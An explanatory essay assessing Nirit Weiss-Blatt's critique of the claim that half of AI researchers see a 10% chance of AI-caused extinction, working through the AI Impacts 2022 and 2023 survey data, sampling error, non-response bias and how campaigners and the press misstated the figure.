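# Nirit Weiss-Blatt's critique of the claim that half of AI researchers see a 10% risk of human extinction

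## The 2022 survey, the claim drawn from it and Weiss-Blatt's objection

In the spring of 2023, newspapers, magazines and a widely watched online talk repeated the claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction. The figure comes from a survey that AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI co-founded by Katja Grace, sent to machine learning researchers in the summer of 2022. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, went through the published answers in April 2023 and declared the claim false.

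Weiss-Blatt studies how the press covers technology. Her book *The Techlash and Tech Crisis Communication* is named after the "techlash", the turn from admiring to hostile coverage of the technology industry. She also writes a newsletter called AI Panic. She worries about deepfakes, bias, security holes and a lack of accountability in AI, and thinks talk of extinction draws attention away from these problems.

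### The survey

AI Impacts calls its questionnaire the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). Grace led the first round in 2016 and further rounds in 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2022 round, the team listed everyone who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences, and randomly split the list with another group running its own survey. It emailed everyone on its share whose address it could find, about 4,271 people according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). Between 12 June and 3 August, 738 of them responded, some only in part, for a response rate of 17%.

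Three questions in the questionnaire mentioned extinction. Most of it covered other topics, such as when machines will outperform human workers, what drives progress in AI and how much safety research society should pay for.

The outcome question concerned the long-run effect on humanity of "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), the survey's term for unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100% probability among five outcomes: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

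For the general extinction question, respondents estimated the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. For the loss-of-control question, they estimated the probability of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing the same outcome. The team added both questions in 2022 because "extremely bad" might cover disasters well short of extinction. It showed each question to only a random subset of respondents, which is why the counts in the table differ so much.

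| Question | Answers | Median | Share who gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome question ("extremely bad") | 559 | 5% | 48% |
| General extinction question | 149 | 5% | under half |
| Loss-of-control question | 162 | 10% | half (81 people) |

A median of 5% means that when the answers are ranked by size, the middle one is 5%. Half of the respondents gave that much or more. Grace (2023), in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, warned against misreading this as about 5% of researchers expecting a catastrophe. The median can also differ from the mean. If five people answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%, their median is 5% and their mean is about 15%. The real answers to the outcome question were distributed similarly, with a median of 5% and a mean of 14%. A quarter of the respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero, and 9% put it at 50% or higher.

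That is also why "half say at least 10%" and "the median is 5%" can both describe the same set of answers. On the outcome question, 48% of respondents answered 10% or above. If about a dozen more of the 559 had answered 10%, the median would have been 10%. The popular figure is therefore close to the data on this question, and it matches the loss-of-control question. It doesn't match the general extinction question, where the median of 5% means that fewer than half of respondents answered 10% or more.

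In the table, the loss-of-control question drew higher numbers than the broader question about AI catastrophe. It should have drawn lower ones, because any catastrophe that comes from losing control of AI is also a catastrophe that comes from AI. AI Impacts suggested that the result could be due to chance, since different people saw the two questions, or to the representativeness heuristic, the habit of finding a more specific story more likely.

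### How the claim spread

By late May 2023, AI Impacts' list of notable places that cited the survey had ten entries. Five were articles in The New York Times, including pieces by Ezra Klein, David Wallace-Wells and German Lopez. The others included The Economist, Vox, Politico and Bloomberg. But the versions of the claim that reached the most people came from campaigners.

On 9 March 2023 Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology, gave a talk called "The AI Dilemma" to a private audience in San Francisco. The center was already known for its warnings about social media. In the transcript published by The Singju Post, the speaker says twice, for effect, that half of AI researchers believe there is "a 10% or greater chance that humans go extinct" because we cannot control AI. The speaker then asks whether you would board a plane if half the engineers who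 make it gave it a 10% chance of going down. The video of the talk, Center for Humane Technology's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), went online on 5 April and has had more than three million views. Its description cites the AI Impacts survey by name.

This wording follows the loss-of-control question, and the number is right for the people who answered it. But it attributes their answers to "AI researchers" in general. It also omits "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so a question about extinction or something comparably bad is presented as one about extinction alone. Nobody can say how many respondents had disempowerment in mind, because the question did not separate the two outcomes.

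Harris and Raskin repeated the comparison in The New York Times on 24 March, in *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, an essay they wrote with the historian Yuval Noah Harari (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023). The essay is more careful than the talk in keeping disempowerment, in brackets, and referring to half of "those surveyed", but it is worse in other respects. It describes the respondents as "over 700 top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies". AI Impacts had selected people who had a paper at one of two conferences, whoever employed them, so a student with one accepted paper qualified. The 700 are the people who answered any part of the survey, several times as many as answered either question about disempowerment. The essay also attaches the 10% figure to the wording of the general extinction question, where the median was 5%.

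The essay's argument depends more on the airplane analogy than on the statistic, and the analogy is a poor fit. Engineers who fear for a particular plane have built it and can inspect it, whereas the respondents were guessing about machines that did not exist yet, over a period with no end date. The essay also omits that respondents to the outcome question gave, on average, a 50% probability to the two good outcomes together and 31% to the two bad ones.

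A month later the physicist Max Tegmark, of the Future of Life Institute, made a similar analogy with an asteroid instead of a plane. In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, an essay for Time, Tegmark (2023) wrote that "half of AI researchers" put the odds of AI wiping out humanity at 10% or higher. Later in the essay he refers to "half of all AI researchers". He too leaves out disempowerment, and neither sentence includes the number of people who answered.

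Other outlets then repeated the claim from these secondhand versions. Futurism repeated Tegmark's sentence unchanged. In May, Manila Bulletin's *The dark side of AI* described the respondents as researchers whom Harris and Raskin "spoke to". BroBible's *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go Extinct* omitted the 10% from its headline. Read literally, that headline is too mild, since three quarters of the respondents to the outcome question gave an extremely bad outcome some chance above zero, but few readers will have taken it literally.

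On NBC's evening news in March, the anchor Lester Holt introduced the same two campaigners by saying that "nearly half" of the researchers in a survey saw at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad outcome like human extinction". A user of the Effective Altruism Forum transcribed the sentence under the title *Video Link*. It is no longer than the inaccurate versions, but it is a fair summary of the outcome question.

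The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* (2023) recounts an interview in which the technology reporter Kara Swisher told Harris that his figure came from a survey that had a single question, around 150 responses and no peer review. Harris answered, "Don't trust one survey." Swisher was right about peer review and roughly right about the number of responses, but the survey had dozens of questions. Harris's answer was a significant concession, because his talk and essay had both relied on one survey.

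The Daily Beast read too much into the exchange. Its article says Harris published the Times essay "weeks later", implying that he had conceded the point and then gone ahead anyway. But when the Center for Humane Technology's *Feed Drop* (2023) re-released the interview on 2 June, it called the conversation recent, so Harris probably spoke to Swisher after the essay appeared. Most of the people AI Impacts contacted never saw the question, so the article's statement that only 3% of them "answered the question at all" misleadingly suggests mass refusal.

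### Weiss-Blatt's case

Weiss-Blatt first attacked the statistic in posts of 21 April 2023. She made her full argument five days later in *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, an article for the technology blog Techdirt. In it she mainly criticizes the talk by Harris and Raskin, which by her count mentions the survey three times. In *The AI Dilemma's Panic-as-a-Business* (2023), on her blog, she reduced her complaints about the talk to three: it frightens people with monstrous pictures of AI, frightens them with dubious survey numbers, and distracts them from real issues. Her argument about the survey rests on five premises.

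1. Too few people answered. Of the 738 respondents, 149 (20%) answered the general extinction question and 162 (22%) the loss-of-control question. She adds a count by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who found that only 81 people had given 10% or more.
2. Those who answered do not speak for AI researchers. AI Impacts wrote only to people from two machine learning conferences, 17% of them responded, and some of those were students, whereas the field has hundreds of thousands of researchers.
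3. The questions were vague. They left "disempowerment of the human species" undefined and set no date. Grace herself, when a podcast host asked whether answers that shift so much with the wording deserve attention, replied that things can be "very noisy" and still be good evidence on average.
4. The people behind the survey had an interest in alarming results. Much of AI Impacts' money came from organizations close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources and that spends heavily on extinction risk from AI. Grace has written that AI seems "decently likely" to destroy humanity.
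5. The press and the campaigners repeated the number without checking it.

She also objects that the survey lacked serious statistical analysis and had not been published in a peer-reviewed journal. She compares the AI Impacts team studying AI safety to Robert F. Kennedy Jr. studying vaccine safety.

Her article wrongly describes the people contacted as attendees of the two conferences. AI Impacts contacted researchers who had published papers there, a smaller and more expert group. The article also gives the figure of 81 without saying that 162 people answered the loss-of-control question. Mitchell's count therefore confirms that half of those respondents gave a probability of 10% or more, but it also shows how few people that was.

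Weiss-Blatt uses these premises to argue both that the survey is unreliable and that the sentence about "half of all AI researchers" is false. Her first three premises, if they hold, support the first conclusion well enough, but they do not show that the sentence is false. If a sample is too small or too lopsided to tell what researchers think, the true share could be half, a tenth or two thirds. To show that the sentence is strictly false, she would need better evidence of what the rest of the field believes, and the Techdirt article has none. The article does show that people stated the claim as fact without enough evidence to be sure of it. The premise about funders gives readers a reason to look harder at the result, but a motive cannot by itself make the result wrong.

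Her charge against the press can be checked without further data by comparing the published statements with the survey, and it largely holds up. The talk and the Time essay attributed the respondents' views to AI researchers in general, the Times essay attributed to 700 people a figure that came from far fewer, and none of the three gave a response rate.

Weiss-Blatt also holds the effective altruist organizations behind the survey responsible for its "misrepresentation in the media", which is harder to defend. The AI Impacts results page uses the word "respondents", gives the 5% median first and puts the quarter who answered zero right beside the 48%. But the team sometimes used looser wording too. In the title of her post, Grace asked what "ML researchers" expect, and in the text she wrote of what "the median researcher" had answered. The post came out on 8 March 2023, the day before Harris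 and Raskin gave their talk.

### Corrections and later repetition

Weiss-Blatt closed by demanding corrections from The New York Times for the essay by Harari, Harris and Raskin and from Time for Tegmark's. Time's page for Tegmark's essay, last modified in August 2026, still has both sentences and no correction note. A printout of the New York Times essay made on 30 April 2023, only four days after her demand, shows no correction either. In 2026, the Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* (2023), the page for the podcast version of the talk, still listed the claim first among its "major takeaways".

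In February 2024, after AI Impacts had published a larger round of the survey, Weiss-Blatt was the guest on *Follow the Funding of AI Doom*, an AI Inside podcast episode by Howell and Jarvis (2024), where the survey came up along with the funding of AI safety groups. In April 2026, Weiss-Blatt (2026) reviewed a new documentary about AI in *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* and again called the talk "The AI Dilemma" manipulative and dishonest. She said the film's producers had chosen AI as their next subject after watching that talk. Grace was still answering critics of the survey's methods in October 2025, in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, where she attributed most of the criticism to basic misunderstandings.

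The 10% figure has since gained support from outside the survey. When odds of 10% spread worldwide again in September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* traced them to named people and did not mention the survey. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment science team at the AI company Anthropic, had put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton had earlier estimated a 10% to 20% chance of extinction through AI. The article also used an aircraft analogy, in which Boeing's head of safety gives the warning before takeoff.

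## Whether 162 answers are too few

Weiss-Blatt's first premise is that too few people answered. AI Impacts received 149 answers to the general extinction question and 162 to the loss-of-control question, each from between 3% and 4% of the researchers it had contacted. Weiss-Blatt also quotes a smaller figure from Melanie Mitchell, the 81 people who gave 10% or more. Mitchell had checked the claim on her blog that spring and was unconvinced.

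Weiss-Blatt compares the 81, half of the 162 who answered, with the hundreds of thousands of people who do AI research, and calls the step from one to the other "quite a stretch". This is less of a problem than it sounds, because every survey uses the views of a few people to estimate those of many. The precision of a random sample depends on its size and hardly at all on the size of the population, so 162 answers are about as precise for a field of 5,000 as for one of 500,000. How those 162 people came to answer matters much more.

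### Skipping a question and never seeing it

In her posts of 21 April 2023, Weiss-Blatt wrote that only 3% had "responded", and she called this sample bias. Five days later, she wrote in Techdirt that "a much smaller percentage were asked" the extinction questions. The second version is right, and it weakens her charge of bias.

Other critics continued to treat the figure as a response rate. One was Mathias Sundin, who called the claim about AI researchers a factoid, meaning an invention that people present as fact. *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* (2023), an entry on the reading-list site Upcarta, dates his article to 9 May and records that the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge recommended it the next day. Later that year, the Daily Beast also treated the figure as a response rate when it referred to the 3% who "answered the question at all".

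The 3% is the product of two proportions. About 17% of the people AI Impacts contacted took the survey, and about 20% of those answered the general extinction question, which makes roughly 3.5% of everyone contacted. Researchers chose whether to take the survey, but who answered the extinction question depended mostly on the survey software, which assigned questions at random to keep the questionnaire short.

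Suppose that exactly half of the 738 respondents would give a probability of 10% or more. If the software picks 162 respondents at random, about 81 will come from that half, and in 19 draws out of 20 the number will fall between 70 and 92. The draw does not depend on anyone's opinions, so it adds random error but does not bias the result.

Now suppose that all 738 people see the question and choose whether to answer it, and that only 148 of them (20%) would give 10% or more. If 81 of those 148 answer and 81 of the other 590 do, the result is again 81 out of 162, or half, even though only a fifth of the full group would give 10% or more. Survey researchers call this kind of skipping item non-response, and a larger sample does not correct the error it causes.

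The evidence points to the random draw as the reason for the small number of answers. In 2022, a question about when machines could do every human job, which has nothing to do with extinction, drew only 202 usable answers. That figure comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the October 2025 journal paper by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues on the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The paper also reports that over 90% of the people who saw each question answered it, but it doesn't give separate rates for the two years. If the 90% figure holds for 2022, at most 180 people saw the loss-of-control question and at most 18 of them skipped it. Even if all 18 would have answered below 10%, the share who put the risk at 10% or more would fall only from 50% to 45%.

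People who had taken the 2016 survey or a related one from 2019 were not included in the new random draw. According to its results page, AI Impacts gave them their old questions again to compare their answers over time. Those questions had also been assigned at random, so participants had not chosen them. But the general extinction question and the loss-of-control question were new in 2022. If returning participants never saw them, the 149 and 162 answers represent only the new participants, not all 738 respondents. The results page doesn't give the number of returning participants. The effect is probably small, since returning participants tend to be more senior, and seniority made little difference to the answers on extremely bad outcomes in 2023.

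### What chance alone can do

Even a random sample can differ by chance from the pool it came from. The usual measure of this is the 95% margin of error, which for a share p among n answers is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For the loss-of-control question, p is 0.5 and n is 162, so the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25/162), or about 8 percentage points, which gives a range of 42% to 58%. If someone repeatedly drew 162 people from the same pool and calculated the range each time, about 95% of the ranges would contain the pool's true share.

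The outcome question has a smaller margin of error because more people answered it. The result was 48% of 559 answers, so the margin is about 4 points and the range is 44% to 52%. Halving a margin takes about four times as many answers, because the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of answers.

A range of 42% to 58% makes "half" a loose description, and a sample of 162 is too small to tell 45% from 55%. But the objection that 162 answers are simply too few fails, because the sample is large enough to tell half from a quarter. If only a quarter of the pool had given 10% or more, a random draw of 162 people would almost never have included 81 who did.

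These margins account only for sampling error, not for the researchers who ignored the invitation or the respondents who gave up partway through.

### How far AI Impacts' reply carries over to 2022

In AI Impacts' FAQ of October 2025, Grace responded to the complaint that too few people had answered. She wrote that, on average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. The most-skipped question, about when machines could replace AI researchers, was answered by 90%. About 97% of all respondents answered the outcome question, and 95% answered one of the explicit questions about extinction or disempowerment. She concluded that thousands of people had answered, and that critics had mistaken the random assignment of questions for refusal to answer.

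All these figures are for the 2023 survey, as the FAQ says. It adds that the other rounds were "very similar", but 2022 differed on this point. That year, the two explicit questions received 311 answers in total, from about 42% of respondents, because the team put them to only some participants. The outcome question, which was meant for everyone, received 559 answers, or 76%. Grace is right that the low counts do not indicate mass refusal, but her figures of 95% and 97% do not describe the survey that Weiss-Blatt was criticizing.

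The difference in drop-outs is more serious. Grace and colleagues report that 95% of respondents finished the survey in 2023. Only 73% did in 2022, so 202 people started answering and then left. Respondents choose whether to leave, so drop-outs can bias a result in a way that random assignment cannot.

For 2023, Grace tested a worst case in which the least worried 5% of respondents had left early and the least worried 5% of the rest had skipped the explicit question. The median would still have been 5%. The same assumption has a much larger effect for 2022, because 179 of the 738 respondents didn't answer the outcome question. If all 179 would have answered below 10%, the share at 10% or more drops from 48% to 36%. The median would then be the answer now at the 34th percentile, not far above the quarter of respondents who put the chance at zero. If all 179 would have answered 10% or more,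 the share rises to 61%.

Neither extreme is likely. The 2023 questionnaire was nearly identical and included the same questions about extinction, yet only 5% of people left it early. If unworried researchers had quit over those questions in 2022, they should have done so again in 2023. In 2022, 559 people answered the outcome question and 536 reached the end, which also suggests that few quit after answering about extinction. Still, the drop-outs leave more room for error than the 4-point margin does, and Weiss-Blatt's argument would have been better if she had pointed to them instead of the 162 answers.

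### Which question the claim rests on

Weiss-Blatt's complaint about numbers concerns two of the three questions. Her article leaves out the outcome question, which got the most answers. By Mitchell's way of counting, about 268 people gave 10% or more on it, over three times the 81 she found on the loss-of-control question. The best-supported form of the claim in 2023 was that 48% of 559 published researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, with human extinction as the example. That version describes the catastrophe more vaguely.

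The general extinction question is the natural source for a sentence about AI causing human extinction, but it supports the claim least well. Fewer than half of those who answered it in 2022 gave 10% or more. With only 149 answers, the true share in the pool could still have been half, but the result is not evidence that it was.

In the FAQ, Grace argues that the median researcher puts the risk of extinction or something similar at 5% or more, which is a more modest claim than the one Harris and Tegmark spread. To reach this figure, she pools answers to the different versions of the explicit question, since anyone who gives 5% to a narrower catastrophe should give at least 5% to the broader one.

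The inference from the loss-of-control risk to the broader risk holds at 5%, where answers to every version of the question agree, but at 10% direct answers about the broader risk are better evidence. Half of the people who saw the loss-of-control question gave at least 10%, so at least half should give the broader risk at least 10% too. But other respondents were asked about the broader risk directly, and their median answer was 5%.

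### The larger survey of 2023

AI Impacts repeated the survey in October 2023, writing to authors from six publication venues instead of two, and 2,778 people responded. It kept the three questions from 2022 and added a version of the general extinction question limited to the next 100 years. Each respondent was supposed to get the outcome question and one of the other three. The results below come from Grace and colleagues, except for the ranges, which come from the formula above.

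| Question | Answers in 2022 | Gave 10% or more | Answers in 2023 | Gave 10% or more | 95% range for 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome question | 559 | 48% | 2,704 | 38% | 36% to 40% |
| General extinction question | 149 | under half | 1,321 | 47% | 44% to 50% |
| Loss-of-control question | 162 | 50% | 661 | 51% | 47% to 55% |
| General question, next 100 years | not included | – | 655 | 41% | 37% to 45% |

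With four times as many answers, the share on the loss-of-control question moved by one point, and the median stayed at 10%. Mitchell's count of 81 people would now be about 340. The median on the general extinction question stayed at 5%, with 47% of respondents at 10% or more, so the popular figure was close for that question too, though slightly high. If the 2022 results had been flukes of a small sample, they would probably have shifted much more.

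Answers to the outcome question did shift. The share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean probability fell from 14% to 9%. The ranges for the share, 44% to 52% and 36% to 40%, do not overlap, so chance is a poor explanation. The wider choice of venues is also a poor explanation, because researchers from the two original conferences gave answers in 2023 very similar to those of the whole group.

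Researchers may have become less worried about the long run, though it would be odd for their worry to fall on one question and not on the others. The 2022 figure may also have been too high because unworried people had dropped out. That should have inflated the loss-of-control result too, but the share did not fall there. However, 162 answers are too few to rule out a drop of several points. Grace and colleagues report the decline without explaining it.

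The outcome question gave the claim its broadest support in 2022 but its least in 2023. A journalist who relied on it in the spring of 2023 would have had the largest sample available, but the figure fell by ten points within a year and a half.

In the 2023 results, the gap between 38% on the outcome question and 51% on the loss-of-control question is far wider than chance would produce with samples of this size. Ten times as many respondents would narrow the ranges in the table but leave the gap about the same. Grace and colleagues therefore give a range in their abstract, writing that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, "depending on how we asked".

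## Whether the people who answered speak for AI researchers

Weiss-Blatt's second premise is that the respondents do not represent AI researchers. She gives two reasons, which count against different versions of the claim. One is that AI Impacts wrote only to authors at two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. This counts against the version that Harris and Tegmark spread, because "half of AI researchers" includes a great many people who have never published at either conference. It does not count against the narrower claim that half of the researchers who publish at those conferences see a risk of 10% or more.

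Her other reason, which counts against both sentences, is that only 17% of the people contacted took the survey. If worried researchers were more likely to answer, the survey overstates the worry even among the people it contacted. Only a statement about the people who answered, like the one on NBC's evening news, avoids both objections.

### Authors at two conferences, then at six

No complete list of AI researchers exists, so every survey of them starts from a substitute list. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes a University College London survey that took 165,226 names from 43,325 AI papers in a preprint archive. These included people who only apply AI in another science or study it as social scientists. AI Impacts' list for 2022 was far shorter. A random half of it came to about 4,271 people, so the two conferences it drew on had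 perhaps 8,500 authors whose addresses could be found.

AI Impacts also chose the venues for their prestige, which is a reasonable way to learn what accomplished researchers think but a poor way to estimate what share of the whole field holds a view.

For 2023, AI Impacts added authors from three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR). It gathered about 21,800 names and found addresses for 92% of them. Grace and colleagues found similar opinions among authors from the original two conferences, who made up 58% of the sample, but their published comparison covers only when respondents expected each milestone to arrive, not extinction risk. For HLMI, the gap between old and new venues was about three months. The better evidence on risk, though indirect, is that the results of the general extinction question and the loss-of-control question barely changed when the list grew.

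The survey's six venues still leave out some researchers. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face (and not the Melanie Mitchell who counted the 81 answers), complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the list omits FAccT and AIES, the leading conferences on AI and ethics. She is right, and we can't know from the survey how people who publish there would have answered. To shift a total based on some 20,000 invitations, there would have to be many of them, and their answers would have to differ from everyone else's. But leaving out a whole branch of the field is a real defect in a survey used to describe "AI researchers".

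### How far the silent majority could move the result

When someone ignores a survey altogether, survey researchers call it unit non-response. Its possible effect is easy to work out. In 2022, 17.3% of the people contacted responded, and half of the answers to the loss-of-control question were 10% or more. If x is the share of non-respondents who would have done the same, the true share among everyone invited is:

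0.173 × 50% + 0.827 × x

The share of researchers who see a 10% risk of extinction would be about 9% if none of the nonrespondents saw that risk, and about 91% if all of them did. Without some assumption about the nonrespondents, the true share could lie anywhere between those figures, and a larger survey with the same response rate would not narrow the range.

Both ends of that range require the more than 3,500 researchers who didn't respond to all agree. A more realistic question is how much their views would have to differ from respondents' views to undermine the claim. If the true share were 25%, only about 20% of nonrespondents would hold the view that 50% of respondents held, and worried researchers would have taken the survey at three times the rate of the others. The table gives the same calculation for other values.

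| True share at 10% or more | Share among non-respondents | Response rate of those at 10% or more | Response rate of everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 17% | 17% |
| 40% | 38% | 22% | 14% |
| 33% | 30% | 26% | 13% |
| 25% | 20% | 35% | 12% |
| 10% | 2% | 86% | 10% |

If researchers who see a 10% risk of extinction were modestly more willing to answer than other researchers, their true share could be two fifths rather than half. For the true share to be as low as a tenth, the difference in willingness would have to be larger than almost any survey could produce.

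Commenters on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a post about the 2023 round, disputed how large the gap really was. One, called "lilly", pointed out that leading medical journals want response rates above 60%, and argued that at 15% nobody can rule out serious bias. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked how large that bias might be. About 40% of respondents had put the risk at 10% or more. He estimated that for the true share to be only 20% of the field, worried researchers would have to be three times as likely to answer as the rest, and said even a factor of two would surprise him. The biggest differences in response rate between demographic groups were a factor of about 1.5, so he guessed that the true share might be 30% or 50%.

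Lilly is right that a 15% response rate leaves room for bias, and Christiano's factor of 1.5 is a guess, not a measurement. But Christiano's question about how large the bias is likely to be is more useful, because the response rate only limits how large it could be. If half of respondents saw a 10% risk, as the 2022 claim says, the true share would be 40% if worried researchers were 1.5 times as likely to answer as the others, and 60% if the others were 1.5 times as likely to answer.

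### What people knew when they decided to answer

Worried researchers would be more likely to answer a survey only if they knew what it was about. In 2022, Grace described the topic in very broad terms and did not mention risk. The invitation linked to the Google Scholar page of the 2016 survey, which does not mention extinction either. The 2023 invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress", but it linked to the earlier rounds and included some of the team's names and affiliations. By then newspapers had been printing the extinction figure for months, so recipients could more easily guess that the survey would ask about extinction. The 2022 survey, which Weiss-Blatt criticized, is therefore less open to this objection than the 2023 survey.

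People could also open the survey and leave without answering anything, as 492 of the 3,270 who opened it in 2023 did. They could see at most three pages before they had to answer a question, and only the third page mentioned extinction. Even if all 492 had left because they thought the risk was below 10%, counting them would lower the share who put the risk at 10% or more on the loss-of-control question from 51% to 43%.

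AI Impacts adds that people who would avoid a survey because it asks about extinction should also quit when they reach the question, but only about 5% quit in 2023. A larger share quit in 2022, so the argument is weaker for that year.

The team also offered people money, which gave them a reason to answer unrelated to their opinions. In 2022 it usually offered payment, including $50 in the final round. In 2023 it tested the effect by offering $50 to one randomly chosen 5% of the list and nothing to another 5%. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team offered everyone $50 for a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes. However, Christiano noted that payment may attract academics and junior employees more than well-paid senior staff.

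Lilly suggested offering $100 to a smaller sample. Grace answered that she had tried $100 and that, if anything, fewer people responded. AI Impacts still lists paying some respondents much more as a way to measure the remaining bias. If people who answer only for a large sum give the same probabilities as the rest, non-response has little effect on the results.

In 2022 Grace also varied the logos and affiliations on the invitation. Some versions named the University of Oxford or its Future of Humanity Institute, some named AI Impacts, and some named the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for warning that AI could destroy humanity. Others had no logo. Every logo combination drew a response rate of 8% to 9% before reminders raised the total to about 17%.

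This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Grace changed other parts of the invitation at the same time and favored versions that seemed to be working. She says it was not a careful experiment. Equal response rates also do not prove that the same kinds of people responded. If a logo attracted ten worried researchers and put off ten unworried ones, the response rate would stay the same but the answers would be biased. Comparing the answers given under each logo would be a better test.

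In an online discussion of Tegmark's essay, one reader called its claim misleading because it held only for the survey's respondents, who were 17% of the people contacted. Another replied that the survey team had taken reasonable steps against nonresponse bias, and offered to bet that a higher response rate would not change the results. The first reader had not known about those steps and now thought the sample was more likely to be representative, but went on to cite Melanie Mitchell's doubts. Neither defended Tegmark's wording, and the second agreed that anyone who cites the survey should give its response rate.

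### Respondents who had thought little about the subject

AI Impacts' most direct test of bias uses a 2023 survey question about how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The five options ranged from "very little" (for example, "I can't remember thinking about this") to "a great deal" (for people with a particular interest in the topic). Grace looked only at respondents who answered "very little" or "a little". People who have barely thought about the subject are unlikely to have spent 15 minutes on a survey because they fear extinction. This group's median across the three explicit extinction questions was 5%, the same as for all respondents.

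The test is good evidence that the 5% median does not come from people who were already very worried about AI. It doesn't show this for the 10% claim, because the median among respondents who had thought little about the subject could be 5% whether 45% of them or only 10% gave an answer of 10% or more. The test also cannot show whether these respondents differ from people who had also thought little about the subject but ignored the email.

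The choice of threshold seems to matter. Grace and colleagues report a median of 9% among respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal", so leaving those people out would probably lower the share who gave 10% or more. It is hard to say by how much, because the paper's figures are inconsistent. In one table, 34% of those who had thought little and 71% of those who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. But only 38% of all respondents gave 10% or more on that question, which would leave only about 27 such answers among the 970 or so remaining respondents, most of whom had given the subject a moderate amount of thought. Another table gives a median of 5% for respondents who had thought more, which is impossible if 71% of them gave more than 10%.

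A rougher calculation avoids the faulty table. AI Impacts reports that 10.3% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about the subject, and uses this as an approximate ceiling on the share who work on AI safety. If all of them gave 10% or more, removing them would lower the result of the loss-of-control question from 51% to 45%, and that of the general extinction question from 47% to 41%. This group could therefore have raised the figures by about six points at most. People with a milder interest, who are far more numerous, could have raised them further.

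### Who stayed away

For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person on the list, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. The abstract's summary, "most groups responded at similar rates", is generous, and the abstract omits the overall response rate.

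Different response rates bias a result only if the groups also have different opinions. Women expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the people on the list, so weighting them by their proper share could shift the total by at most about three percentage points. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave a median of 10% on the extinction questions, against 5% for those from Europe and North America, so their underrepresentation makes the survey slightly understate concern among the people invited. Respondents in industry and academia had the same median of 5%.

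Margaret Mitchell suspects that the respondents skew toward junior people, who have fewer emails to answer and may be keener to have a say. She ignored her own invitation because she generally doesn't do unpaid favors for strangers who email her, although the invitation included an offer of $50. The citation figures support her suspicion about who responds, but give less support to the idea that this changes the result. Of respondents with 1,000 or more citations, 59% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. Among those with 20 or more years in their field, the share was 48%, so long experience may go with somewhat less worry. These figures also use a threshold of 5% rather than 10%.

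Public records show a researcher's employer and citations, but not the opinions that led them to delete the survey invitation. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read through the 2023 questions and declined to answer because of how they approached the subject. Refusals like his bias a survey. But some sceptics do take part. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, also disliked the questions about extinction, but he answered the survey and later regretted it.

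In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who did not want to take the survey a link where they could say why. Out of tens of thousands of people, about a dozen used it. Two of 12 included reasons tied to their views. They did not want to help campaigns to slow AI down, or to draw attention to long-term risks at the expense of systemic problems. Grace thinks such motives might account for something like 10% of non-respondents, though she doubts the share is that high.

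If 10% of the 2022 non-respondents had stayed away for such reasons and would all have answered below 10%, and if the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the true share answering 10% or more on the loss-of-control question would be 46% instead of 50%. If the proportion staying away for such reasons were two in twelve, the share would be 43%. Twelve volunteers are far too few to settle that proportion, and some who said they lacked time might have made time for a subject that worried them. Still, open objectors would have to be several times as common as this to bring the share down to a quarter.

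### Response rates in other surveys

AI Impacts heard from 17% of the people on its list in 2022 and 15% in 2023, which are good response rates for the field. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people to take their survey, without offering payment. Of these, 7,595 started it and 5,318 completed it, and the team analyzed 4,260 responses. The team reports a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the number who started. AI Impacts puts that survey's rate at 4%, which matches the number analyzed. Counting only people who finished, the rates are about 5% for O'Donovan and colleagues and 14% for AI Impacts in 2023. O'Donovan and colleagues assume that some self-selection affected their results, and they cite another survey of AI scientists with a response rate of 8%.

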